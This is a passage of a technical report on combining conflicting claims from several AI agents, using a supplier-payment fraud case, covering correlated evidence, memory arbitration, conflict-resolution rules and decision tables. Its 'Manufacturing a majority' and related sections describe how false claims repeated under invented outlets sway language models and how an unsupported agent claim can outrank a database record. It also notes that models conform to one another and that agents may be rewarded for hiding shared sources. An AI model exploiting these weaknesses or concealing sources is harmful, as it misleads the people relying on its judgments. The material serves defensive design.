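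To estimate r, the company can look at past genuine and false accounts separately. Two accurate agents often agree because both are right, so their overall rate of agreement would be misleading. Suppose A and B each returned "genuine" for 40% of false accounts. If they erred independently, both would do so for 16% of false accounts, and if B always copied A, both would do so for 40%. If both actually did so for 28%, halfway between the two, r is 0.5.

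With the same correlation, both agents would return "genuine" for 72% of genuine accounts. Their joint answer would have a likelihood ratio of 72/28, or 2.57. The discount formula gives 2.52, which is close even though these errors aren't normally distributed. A company with enough past cases could use the joint frequencies instead of the formula. But three agents with three possible answers each can return 27 combinations, and most would be rare.

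Either estimate may be too low for fraud if the past cases were mostly ordinary mistakes. Agents reading an honest email often make different mistakes, but a good forgery can mislead all of them at once.

### Conservative fusion when the correlation is unknown

If the company can't estimate the correlation, it can use a rule that is safe for any correlation. Shao and colleagues discuss two, covariance intersection and the cautious rule, and point out that both give up information to protect against repeated evidence.

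Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, combines numerical estimates by adding their precisions with weights that sum to 1. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by its variance. The usual method for independent estimates adds the precisions in full. For example, if two estimates each have a variance of 4, each has a precision of 0.25. The usual method adds these to get 0.5, which is a variance of 2. Covariance intersection takes half of each and gets 0.25, so the variance stays at 4. A second estimate of the same quality therefore never makes the result look more certain.

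For yes-or-no claims, the layer can similarly average the log-likelihood ratios within each group. A, B and C each contribute ln 2, so their average is ln 2. Adding D's claim in full gives 0.286 again. The layer shouldn't average D's claim in with the others, because that would dilute the only evidence from outside the email.

Denœux's cautious rule of 2008 makes the same correction to Dempster-Shafer masses. Dempster's rule multiplied the undecided masses of A, B and C, which left 0.125 undecided. The cautious rule instead keeps the smallest undecided mass, 0.5, so three identical claims count as one. Combining the result with D's claim by Dempster's rule lowers "genuine" from 0.583 to 0.167, with 0.667 on "not genuine" and 0.167 on "undecided".

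These rules are conservative about evidence, but they don't always protect the company's money. In the supplier case they do, because the repeated claims they discount favour payment. If A, B and C had each found signs of forgery in the email, the same rules would weaken their warning.

### What counting once costs

Shao and colleagues use puzzles in which two sources each give three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. This setup makes it possible to calculate exactly what each rule loses. The dependence between two reports from the same source is the correlation between whether each is right. It takes four values, with 744 puzzles at each, or 2,976 in total.

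The dependence determines where errors arise. At 0, the source is always right, and each report has its own 35% chance of misreporting it. In the supplier case, the email would be truthful and only the agents could err. At 1, the reports always repeat the source correctly, but the source is right only 65% of the time. The agents would then read the email perfectly, and any error would come from the email.

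The table gives the exact weight of three agreeing reports, in units of one independent report, and the mean squared error of three rules, measured against the exact probability.

| Dependence | Source is right | Report garbles the source | Weight of three agreeing reports | Error: keep the earliest report | Error: majority per source | Error: count every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35.0% | 3.000 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 | 0 |
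| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0296 |

Counting each source once is exact only when the source's reports are fully dependent. At any lower level of dependence, it discards some evidence, and at levels of 0 and 0.3, keeping only the earliest report is worse than counting all six. Most of the discarded evidence is in the second report. At a dependence of 0.3, a second agreeing report adds 0.527 times as much evidence as an independent report, and a third adds 0.176 times as much, which falls to 0.031 at a dependence of 0.6.

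The majority rule does better than keeping the earliest report because some sources' reports split two to one. One report on each side cancels out, so a split source is worth exactly one report at every correlation below 1. The majority rule gives it that weight, whereas the earliest report is the dissenting one a third of the time. The majority rule seems the best of the three for a company that can't measure the correlation, since its largest error is much smaller than that of the others. These figures apply only to groups of three reports with this reliability.

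The discount formula also differs slightly from the exact weights. With r set to the dependence, it gives 1.875 instead of 1.702 at a dependence of 0.3, and 1.364 instead of 1.274 at 0.6. The error is larger when sources are split. At 0.3, the formula would count the one remaining vote as 0.63 of a report, although that vote should count in full.

A discount can be too strong even when reports are pure copies. *Consensus Is Not Evidence*, a conference submission on agents that retrieve overlapping sets of documents, divides a claim's weight by a factor that grows as the claim overlaps more with others. When Shao and colleagues adapted this discount to their puzzles, each report counted as one fifth, so three agreeing reports together counted as 0.6 of a report, less than one report would alone. The discount was designed for partial overlap and may work better there.

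### How an obedient model gets further from the truth

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that followed the instruction to count each source once in every independent-report puzzle, ended up further from the right probability. For example, suppose the prior is 0.5, the dependence is 0, and all six reports are "yes". Each report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, so the right probability is 0.976. Counting each source once uses only two of the reports and gives 0.775, which would be right if the reports were copies.

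Shao and colleagues found that Opus and Sol hardly needed the instruction at any level of dependence. Without it, Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 puzzles, and Sol did so in 2,975. When given the instruction, both models followed it in every puzzle, so any error in the rule carried over to their answers.

Claude Haiku 5.5 usually followed the instruction too, but it had been giving agreeing reports too much weight. Its error without the instruction rose with the dependence, while the error of the rule fell:

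| Dependence | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

GPT-6 Luna instead often ignored the reports and repeated the prior probability stated in the prompt, in 1,578 of 2,972 valid answers without the instruction and 1,266 of 2,976 with it. When the reports were independent, the instruction brought its answers closer to the exact probability on average, although 164 of its 165 answers that matched the rule's came in puzzles where the rule's answer was simply the prior. Checking whether a model follows a rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule improves its answers.

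A gentler note was safer. It told the models that copies add no information and that they should neither overcount nor undercount different reports from one source. It never raised the error of any of the four models by more than 0.0002 at any level. But when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the instruction did. A similar experiment, *Copies or Sources?* (2026), found that statements about sources could also reduce the weight models gave to documents that really were distinct, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

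The excellent results of Opus and Sol depend on exact figures for reliability and dependence, which the prompt supplied but a company rarely has. With these figures, both models came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 puzzles. When Shao and colleagues withheld some of the figures in a follow-up and described the dependence only in words, Opus came that close in 319 of the 998 puzzles and Sol in 435.

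### Many readings by one model

Bara measured how much repeated readings by one model are worth. A small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies and estimated the total from three figures. The memo could differ from the company's true revenue, so an estimate could be wrong because of the memo or the model's arithmetic. Bara combined up to 32 estimates and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

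When the calculation treated the estimates as independent, a range based on one reading contained the true revenue in 94.0% of cases, but a range based on 32 readings of the same memo contained it in only 26.3%. The extra readings made the range much narrower but hardly more accurate.

When Bara allowed for the shared memo, the range contained the true revenue in 85% to 94% of cases. A gap remained because the model tended to repeat its own errors. The errors in two readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. When Bara also allowed for this correlation, the share rose to between 94% and 95%. Bara decided to test this second correction after seeing the first fall short, but estimated the correlation from separate memos.

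If the memo were the only shared source of error, r would be 0.33, and three readings would count as about 1.8 independent ones under the discount formula. The model's repeated errors raise r to about 0.81, so three readings count as 1.14 and 32 count as only 1.22. If A, B and C all ran on such a model, counting the email once would be nearly right.

In another test, Bara kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With 16 separate memos, the simple calculation and the one that allowed for shared memos both scored 92.7%. The experiment used one model and one type of document, so the correlations may be quite different for other models or documents.

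Using agents from different companies may not stop them from failing on the same questions. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared many models on 27,842 questions. Their median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.498, but the median correlation left after allowing for each question's difficulty was −0.018. Most of the shared failures therefore seem to come from questions that are hard for every model. Models that failed on the same questions also didn't tend to come from the same developer.

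Zinner's result is a good reason not to infer a hidden common flaw from high agreement between agents. But a decision layer usually can't tell how hard a case is, so it still can't treat the agents' errors as independent. For example, three agents that all find a skilful forgery difficult are likely to be wrong together, even if different developers built them.

### Agent memories with a common origin

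Double counting can build up when agents store their conclusions in a shared memory. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan et al., 2026) describes how several agents may write memories that descend from one source. A later search finds all of them, and a vote counts each as separate evidence. The system then stores the result as a new memory, which adds weight to the same error in the next vote. Searches worsen the problem by favouring similar entries, so they may return five versions of one claim and miss the entry that contradicts it.

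Lin and colleagues propose a method called Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA). It works roughly as follows.

1. A trained network reads the question and the retrieved memories, and estimates how strongly each memory belongs to each of several underlying pieces of evidence. Provenance records influence the estimate but don't determine it.
2. The method estimates how many independent pieces of evidence are present. Each piece counts according to the memory that represents it most strongly, so adding more versions doesn't raise the count.
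3. For each piece of evidence, it averages the support that the memories give to an answer. It weights this average by the estimated reliability of the source and adds up the results.
4. If there is too little independent evidence or no clear answer, it runs a new search or traces a memory back to its origin. It stops when the evidence is sufficient or it has used up its search budget.

In the supplier case, an ideal assignment would put A, B and C under one piece of evidence and D under another, for an effective total of two. If a search had returned only A, B and C, the total would be one, which would be a reason to look for a source like the register.

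CAMA doesn't rely on provenance alone because two claims from one document may be redundant for one question and complementary for another. For example, one agent may take an account number from the email while another takes the next delivery date. Both claims are useful to someone preparing a payment, but they don't confirm each other. A fixed layer can handle this simple case by comparing only claims about the same question.

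Lin and colleagues report that CAMA beat existing methods on several benchmarks. But a trained network groups the memories, so an auditor can't check that step with the kind of arithmetic used above. CAMA also averages within each piece of evidence, so it gives no extra weight to evidence that has been carefully reread, as with a rule that counts each source once.

### Agreement without accuracy

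Agents that share sources or errors can agree more without giving better answers. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

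Nine models then acted as editors and decided which papers to accept. When they were given the AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers, compared with 5.8% when they were given human reviews. The conference may sometimes have been wrong, so these figures measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. They still show that models can all reach the same decision because of the reviews they read.

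*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* finds that the same share of votes can mean reliable agreement or false consensus, depending on how the agents communicated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that models may have learned to conform, so a confident message from one agent can lead others to agree without giving them any evidence. The combining layer can avoid some of this by collecting each agent's claim before the agents see one another's answers. If agent B sees agent A's answer first, B's record should list A's claim as an input.

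Having a model review the result doesn't reliably help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared information feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under a majority vote and when the decision was made by a judge that could see the original material. The study suggests recording which information supports a conclusion and which connections an agent has added, so that later agents don't mistake a repeated interpretation for new support.

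*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no statistic of the agents' outputs, however elaborate, can tell a right consensus from a wrong one. Methods that estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement measure how closely each agent's answers follow some hidden factor, and we can't tell from the outputs whether that factor is the truth. For A, B and C, that factor could be what the email says.

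### Finding copies without tags

Claims from outside the company's own system often have no reliable tags, so the layer may have to infer which ones are copies. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed a way to do this for databases that combine facts from many sources. Their method infers from the data which sources depend on one another and reduces the weight of their votes.

Shared errors are particularly useful evidence of copying. Two accurate sources will agree on many correct values without copying, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake in a phone number. Shared errors are much weaker evidence for yes-or-no claims, such as whether something is genuine, because two agents that are both wrong must give the same answer.

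Comparing the wording is easier but less dependable. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a standard detector for near-duplicate text on 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a similar article from another outlet. In a separate test, the detector caught 92% of reprints with ordinary edits but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

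A second test checked for names that didn't appear in the earlier report, since a rewrite rarely contains new ones. It distinguished language models' rewrites from independent reports very well, but recognised only 17% of ordinary news articles that derived from the same source.

Bara shows that similarity can be badly misleading when it is the only evidence that reports share a source. A program grouped four reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing the style of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara made the styles artificially different, so the contrast is stronger than it would usually be. For agents inside the company's own system, it is much safer to record the sources when the agents read them.

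### Manufacturing a majority

Repeating a false claim can make it more convincing to a language model before the claim reaches the decision layer. Metales and colleagues gave four models false statements about invented people, along with either one news report or three identical reports from different invented outlets.

| Model | Accepted with one report | Accepted with three copies | Accepted with three copies and a note that they share one source |
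|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the statements and phi4 accepted 62%, so an attacker could gain more by attributing a claim to several invented publishers than by repeating it under one. The models in this test are small or fairly old, and they had no other information about the people, so the effect may be weaker with current models and familiar facts.

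Repetition can also crowd out better evidence. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) gave single agents all the facts they needed to solve a puzzle, then repeated the facts that several agents already shared, without removing any facts or adding false ones. With eight copies of each shared fact, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% for one model and from 54% to 9% for another.

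Grouping claims by source in the decision layer wouldn't prevent these failures, because they happen inside an agent. If a criminal sends the same message three times, agent A may become more likely to return "genuine", but the layer would still receive only one claim from A. Removing copies before an agent reads them can help. In a test with real news articles, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the inserted false claims. When Metales and colleagues gave it only one report from each group of copies, the rate fell to 9%, or to 14% for rewritten copies and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

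An attacker can also add fake participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the truth beyond what earlier reports contained. Such a report can come from a real agent with its own name and argument, even if nobody intended to deceive. Any system that gives more weight to independent evidence also rewards agents for hiding a shared source, which is another reason for the system to fill in the list of sources itself.

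Claims can share a source even when their tags accurately list different documents. Suppose the criminal with access to the supplier's mailbox sends the email, a forged invoice and a forged letter from the bank, and A, B and C each read a different one. A layer that grouped claims by document would count all three separately and again give a probability of 0.615. The company should therefore group documents by who could have controlled them, and treat everything that arrived through the supplier's mailbox as one source.

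People can still coordinate through separate channels without copying one another, for example by backing up the email with a fake website and a phone call. Metales and colleagues describe such collusion as an open problem, and neither provenance tags nor text comparison would reliably reveal it. The register is valuable in the supplier case because the criminal would have to change a record that someone else maintains.

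## Rules for settling contradictory claims

When the layer counts the email only once, the supplier case has two conflicting sources. The email supports "genuine" and the register supports "not genuine". Combining likelihood ratios would give a probability, but many companies lack the past cases needed to estimate them, so they use a simpler rule that picks one claim or keeps both. Before applying any such rule, the layer should check that the claims contradict each other.

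### Checking that the conflict is real

Two claims can differ for several reasons, and each needs a different response.

| Why the claims differ | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | One agent returns "mismatch" and another "not genuine" | Translate both into the same value and treat them as agreeing |
| Different times | The supplier used one account until May and another from June | Keep both with their dates, and use the one that applies on the payment date |
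| Different questions | One agent checked the supplier's French branch and another its German branch | Store the claims under separate questions |
| Real contradiction | Two sources name different owners for the same account on the same day | Apply the rule for settling conflicts |

Real contradictions may be a minority of apparent ones. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a dataset of search queries likely to return conflicting pages, with the type of conflict labeled by people. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the counts for all 458 queries. In 161 cases the pages agreed apart from wording or level of detail, and in another 115 they gave different answers that could all be correct. So for 60% of the queries, nobody had to choose between sources. A further 115 queries involved opinions or disputed research, and 62 involved outdated information. Only 5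 involved misinformation, so the dataset provides little evidence about fraud.

*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a language model to respond according to the type of conflict. If information is outdated, the model should prefer the most recent credible source. If opinions differ, it should present them neutrally. If some sources are false, it should correct them using more credible ones.

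A criminal benefits when a company mistakes a real contradiction for outdated information. The email announces a new account, so the register's entry looks old, and a rule that prefers newer information would favour the email. The layer should treat the entry as outdated only if evidence from outside the supplier's mailbox supports the change.

Software can rule out many false conflicts by storing each claim under a precise key. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that does this for software projects. Its key consists of the thing described, the property, the code branch and the environment. Two agents can therefore report different database versions for the test and live systems without conflict. For a claim about a supplier, the key might contain the legal entity, the account number and the payment date.

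Two agents' proposals can conflict even when both rest on accurate information. For example, each may propose to spend the last €10,000 of a budget on a different genuine invoice. Zhou and colleagues call this a coordination conflict. Their system keeps both proposals and plans again, but they don't present this approach as validated.

### Last write wins

The simplest rule keeps the claim with the latest timestamp. It requires no understanding of the claims, and it ensures that copies of a database on different machines end up with the same value. But as Jlassi and colleagues point out, that value can be wrong. They cite Amazon's Dynamo, a database that can return several conflicting versions to an application but in practice keeps the last one.

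In the supplier case, last-write-wins would make the decision depend on which agent finishes last. The stored answer is "not genuine" if D finishes last and "genuine" otherwise. If every finishing order is equally likely, the company pays the new account three times out of four. Speeding up the register lookup would make that payment even more likely.

The rule works better for values that change often and have one trusted source, such as a parcel's location as reported by the courier.

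### Precedence and vetoes

Strict precedence ranks sources and accepts the claim from the highest-ranked one. If database records rank above documents, as in the Tracer's authority scores, the layer follows agent D's register and returns "not genuine", no matter how many agents read the email.

A veto ranks answers instead. If any agent returns "not genuine", the company doesn't pay. Agent D's mismatch is enough to block payment, so the result is the same.

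The two rules give different results when the evidence is reversed. Suppose agent A finds signs of forgery in the email, but the account matches the register. Strict precedence would approve the payment, whereas a veto would block it.

The table uses the illustrative rates from earlier to show the drawbacks of each rule. For example, each email reader reports "not genuine" for 10% of genuine accounts and 40% of false ones. The table also assumes that D otherwise reports a match, and that D's errors are independent of errors in reading the email.

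| Rule | Genuine accounts blocked | False accounts paid |
|---|---|---|
| The register always takes precedence | 15% | 25% |
| Any agent can veto; A, B and C always agree | 24% | 15% |
| Any agent can veto; A, B and C err independently | 38% | 5% |

Letting agents veto payments stops more fraud but also blocks more genuine suppliers. Each extra agent with a veto can increase both effects, and a single faulty one could stop every payment.

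### The XACML combining algorithms

Access-control systems have long had to combine several decisions into one. XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS, defines a language for rules about who may use a resource. Each rule can return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if it doesn't cover the request, or "Indeterminate" if an error prevents an answer. A combining algorithm then turns these results into one decision.

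- Deny-overrides returns "Deny" if any rule does.
- Permit-overrides returns "Permit" if any rule does.
- First-applicable goes through the rules in their listed order and returns the first "Permit" or "Deny".
- Permit-unless-deny returns "Permit" unless some rule returns "Deny", even if a rule fails.

These algorithms differ most when a check fails. In the supplier case, "genuine" corresponds to "Permit" and "not genuine" to "Deny". The table shows the results when A, B and C all return "genuine".

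| Algorithm | D reports a mismatch | D's lookup fails | The register has no entry, and D returns "NotApplicable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | block | undecided | pay |
| Permit-overrides | pay | pay | pay |
| First-applicable, D listed first | block | undecided | pay |
| First-applicable, A listed first | pay | pay | pay |
| Permit-unless-deny | block | pay | pay |

Permit-overrides is dangerous here because a criminal needs to fool only one agent. Permit-unless-deny is safer while the register works, but it approves the payment if the lookup fails. Deny-overrides avoids this by recording what a failed check could have returned. If the check could have returned "Deny", the algorithm won't return "Permit".

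Even under deny-overrides, a payment goes through if the register has no entry for the account and agent D treats this as "NotApplicable". The company should make the register check compulsory for payments and treat a missing entry as a failure.

An earlier version of deny-overrides for combining whole policies converted errors into "Deny", while the current version keeps them as "Indeterminate". Both versions would hold the payment, but the current one lets a clerk see whether the register returned a mismatch or the lookup failed.

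The algorithms can also attach instructions to a decision, such as notifying the fraud team. OASIS warns that under deny-overrides the set of instructions isn't deterministic, because the system may run the checks in any order and stop at the first "Deny", so it can miss instructions from the remaining checks. The decision stays the same. An ordered version runs the checks in their listed order.

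OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps all these algorithms. It also lets users define their own, so a company could add one that requires a successful register check before any payment.

### Decision tables

Precedence rules become hard to follow as exceptions accumulate. A decision table lists them as rows, each pairing conditions with a result. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the industry group OMG, requires the table's author to declare a hit policy, which states what happens if several rows match. Porcelli spoke at QCon AI Boston about using DMN models with AI agents.

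Suppose the company writes two rows:

1. If the register returns a mismatch, block the payment.
2. If most readings of the email return "genuine", pay.

Both rows match in the supplier case, so the result depends on the hit policy.

| Hit policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | the table is invalid because its rows overlap |
| Any | undefined, because the matching rows give different results |
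| Priority, with "block" ranked above "pay" | block |
| First | block, or pay if someone swaps the rows |
| Output order, with "block" ranked above "pay" | block, then pay |
| Rule order | both results, in the order of the rows |
| Collect | both results, in arbitrary order |

Collect can also return the number of matching results, or the sum, minimum or maximum if the results are numbers. The weighted votes discussed earlier could therefore be implemented in a decision table.

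First is common because it always produces an answer, but OMG says such tables are "not considered good practice". Their meaning depends on the order of the rows, which makes them hard to check by hand. Unique is the safest choice because software can detect overlapping rows before the table handles any cases. The company could rewrite its two rows as four that never overlap:

| Register | Email readings | Result |
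|---|---|---|
| mismatch | any | block |
| match | mostly "genuine" | pay |
| match | anything else | ask a person |
| no usable reply | any | ask a person |

The layer must also wait for the agents before it uses the table. Wijngaard (2020) complains in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input* that a lower-ranked row can match while a higher-ranked row still lacks data. If A, B and C finish before D, the original two-row table would return "pay", then change its result to "block" when the mismatch arrives. Wijngaard proposed a new hit policy that returns nothing until the data have ruled out every higher-ranked row. OMG closed the request without a change, arguing that a table should give the correct result for whatever data it receives. The program that calls the table therefore has to wait for agent D, or record that D's lookup timed out.

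### Weighted scores with a minimum margin

Precedence rules ignore how much better one source is than another. A weighted score can account for several qualities, and a minimum margin lets the layer abstain when two scores are close.

The Conflict Resolution Tracer uses the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (recency + verified evidence + track record) / 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. Verified evidence is the stamped verified confidence, and the track record is the agent's trust score, which is 0.5 for a new agent. If the scores of two conflicting claims differ by at least 0.05, the claim with the higher score wins. Otherwise, the Tracer leaves the conflict unresolved. A company can change the weights, the threshold and how fast recency falls.

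In the supplier case, suppose all the claims are new and fully relevant, and no agent has a track record. Agent A's document gives a score of (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75, and agent D's database record gives (1 + 0.90 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.80. The gap is exactly 0.05, so D's claim wins. If D's claim were one minute older than A's, the gap would fall just below 0.05 and the conflict would stay unresolved.

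The result is close because averaging shrinks the difference between the claims. When two claims have the same recency and track record, their evidence scores must differ by at least 0.15 to reach the 0.05 threshold, so a sensor reading at 0.85 can't be chosen over a document at 0.75. Adding another component to the average would make the rule abstain more often unless the threshold were also lowered.

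A margin can also make the result depend on the order in which claims arrive. Suppose the margin is 0.05, the layer compares each new claim with the active one, and three claims with different values score 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68. If they arrive in that order, the second is too close to the first to replace it, but the third scores 0.08 higher than the first and becomes active. If the claim with 0.64 arrives first, it stays active because neither of the others differs from it by 0.05. A layer that has all the claims can avoid this by comparing only the two highest-scoring values.

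Other systems multiply the components. In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that extracts facts from insurance files. It gives a settlement note a weight of 1.0, a letter from a medical provider 0.95, an early note by the insurer's adjuster 0.70 and a phone transcript 0.45. It multiplies this weight by the model's confidence, how recent the document is and how important the document is for that fact.

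Multiplying by self-reported confidence can reverse the intended ranking. If a model is 95% confident about a phone transcript and 60% confident about an adjuster's note, the transcript scores 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 and the note 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, other factors being equal. Lieberthal and colleagues set the weights by hand and warn that poor weights can cause systematic errors. The weights matter most for judgements such as the severity of an injury, on which documents often disagree, and much less for objective facts, on which they rarely conflict.

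### Keeping both claims

The Tracer's pending alternatives preserve the evidence in an unsettled conflict, but the existing claim stays active, which favors the claim that arrived first. If agent A's "genuine" is active and agent D's mismatch is pending, a payment program that reads only the active value would pay the new account. The program must also check for pending alternatives and hold the payment if it finds one.

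The memory built by Zhou and colleagues marks each entry as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A contested claim has lost or remains in dispute, while a superseded claim was once current. Agents using the memory see both the current value and the contested claims, so they don't have to work out the disagreement again from the original documents.

Keeping both claims makes sense only if something can eventually settle the conflict. In the supplier case, a clerk could phone the supplier on a known number, then confirm one claim and close the other. Without such a step, unresolved conflicts would accumulate and employees might start to ignore them.

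### How the Tracer performed

Jlassi and colleagues compared the Tracer with last-write-wins on three benchmarks. PHEME contains rumours from Twitter, and the test used 1,950 of them. QACC contains questions with conflicting web sources, and 495 of the questions were usable. MSM is a synthetic set of 3,456 items about invented people.

A wrong overwrite is a case where the correct value was among the claims but the rule chose another. PHEME's labels are not enough to count these cases. Each pair of figures in the table lists last-write-wins first and the Tracer second.

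| Measure | PHEME | QACC | MSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of cases decided) | 100% → 73.74% | 89.49% → 20.61% | 96.56% → 57.73% |
| Selective accuracy (share of decided cases that were correct) | 16.00% → 17.66% | 38.37% → 42.16% | 58.83% → 69.17% |
| Wrong overwrites, as a share of decided cases | not measurable | 12.19% → 3.92% | 23.28% → 12.73% |
| Accuracy over all cases, with abstentions counted as wrong | 16.0% → 13.0% | 34.3% → 8.7% | 56.8% → 39.9% |

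The reductions in wrong overwrites were statistically significant on both sets where the researchers could measure them. The increase in selective accuracy was significant only on the synthetic set. Accuracy over all cases was lower on every set because the Tracer left many cases undecided. As Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge, last-write-wins would suit a system that must answer every question and can tolerate unnoticed errors.

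The QACC result is weaker than it looks. The researchers set recency and track record to 0.5 for every claim in that test, so versions of the rule that used only one of those signals couldn't rank any claim above another. Those versions still decided 85 cases without a wrong overwrite, presumably because the claims in those cases didn't conflict. The full rule decided 102 cases. If these included the same 85, it settled only 17 real conflicts, getting 7 right and making 4 wrong overwrites.

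By the same reasoning, last-write-wins settled 358 real conflicts with 54 wrong overwrites (15%), compared with 24% for the Tracer. The Tracer's 17 conflicts are too few to show that it chose worse, but they suggest that its low overwrite rate on QACC came from avoiding conflicts rather than settling them more accurately.

On PHEME, a program scored the evidence by using a word list to judge whether a tweet supported a rumour. Choosing by these scores alone was right in only 13.59% of cases, less often than choosing the latest claim. Yet removing the evidence score changed 30% of the Tracer's decisions, more than removing either of the other signals. A combining rule can't make up for poor evidence, and may give it the most influence.

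The synthetic set better supports combining the three signals. Using evidence alone raised wrong overwrites to 24.2% of decided cases, nearly twice the full rule's rate. As with track records, though, the benefit may be smaller on real data.

### When a bare claim beats a database record

An average lets a strong component make up for a weak one. With the Tracer's default settings, this can let a new claim without evidence replace a database record that is only three days old. The table assumes full relevance and no track record.

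| Claim | Recency | Verified evidence | Track record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database record, 72 hours old | 0.125 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.508 |
| New claim by an agent, without evidence | 1.000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.600 |

The gap is 0.092, so the unsupported claim wins. The database record would have won for about the first 21 hours, and the conflict would have stayed unresolved from then until 48 hours. Someone who can get an agent to make an unsupported claim could therefore replace a database record by waiting two days.

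Multiplying the components would make the unsupported claim win by an even larger ratio. It would score 1 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, while the record would score 0.125 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.056.

Letting recency fall more slowly only postpones the problem. If recency halved every 30 days, as in the MSM test, the unsupported claim would win after 60 days instead of two, but a supplier may keep the same bank account for years.

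Evidence would need a weight of at least about 0.66, instead of one third, to decide between a database record and a bare claim regardless of their recency and track record. The rule would then work much like strict precedence for that pair.

A claim's score also depends on which date its timestamp records. If agent D looks up the register today, its claim could carry today's date or the date of the entry's last update. With today's date, D scores 0.80 against 0.75 for the forged email. If the last update was 72 hours ago and D uses that date, its score drops to 0.508 and the email wins. The company should record both dates, and use the lookup date for scoring when the operator keeps the register up to date. The Tracer's recency formula also relies on a timestamp that the agent submits, so the system should check it against the time of arrival.

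### Precedence first, scores second

The layer can prevent an unsupported claim from winning by comparing the type of evidence before it calculates a score:

1. If one claim has a higher-ranking type of evidence, that claim wins.
2. If both have the same type, the layer compares their recency and track records.
3. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the layer keeps both claims.

A database record now takes precedence over an unsupported claim, regardless of the age of either. The rules can still use recency to choose between two database records, where it is more likely to be useful.

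Zhou and colleagues use a similar order to track the state of software projects. Their system first compares the strength of the evidence, giving code changes the most weight and observations already marked as stale the least. It breaks ties by recency and calls a language model only if a tie remains.

On 75 questions with conflicting sources, the system answered 97% correctly, compared with 61% for the best method that combined only the agents' answers and 63% for a single agent. Removing either the symbolic checks or the language model that settles conflicts lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. Because the system includes that model, the 97% doesn't show how well precedence works by itself.

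Precedence does the most harm when the database is out of date. Suppose the supplier really changed banks on Monday, but the register updates once a month. The old entry would override a letter from the new bank until the next update, and the company would either delay its payments or send them to a closed account. The Tracer's average would work better here. After 72 hours, the new letter would score 0.75 and the old entry 0.508. But a forged letter would get the same score, so the average can't distinguish a real change from a fraud.

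A company can reduce the risk of outdated records blocking genuine changes by setting a maximum age for each type of record. When a newer claim contradicts a record past this age, the layer keeps both claims and requests a new lookup or a phone call. An old entry therefore causes a delay rather than a payment to a criminal. The maximum age should depend on how often the fact changes and how often the source updates. For a register updated monthly, a one-day limit would make the layer abstain constantly, while a one-year limit would let the register block genuine changes for months.

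The ranking should also be fairly coarse. The Tracer gives database records an authority of 0.90 and tool outputs 0.85. Under strict precedence, database records would always override tool outputs despite this small difference. If both had the same rank, recency and track record would settle conflicts between them, and unsupported claims would still rank below both.

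## When to act and when to refer the case to a person

With the email counted once, the supplier's account has a 0.286 probability of being genuine. The company still has to choose between blocking the account, paying into it and asking a clerk to investigate. The best choice depends on what each mistake would cost.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a wrong payment costs 20 units, a wrong block costs 5 and a review costs 1. Assume for now that the clerk always finds the right answer. If p is the probability that the account is genuine, the expected costs are:

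- 20(1 − p) for paying, because the payment is a mistake only if the account is false;
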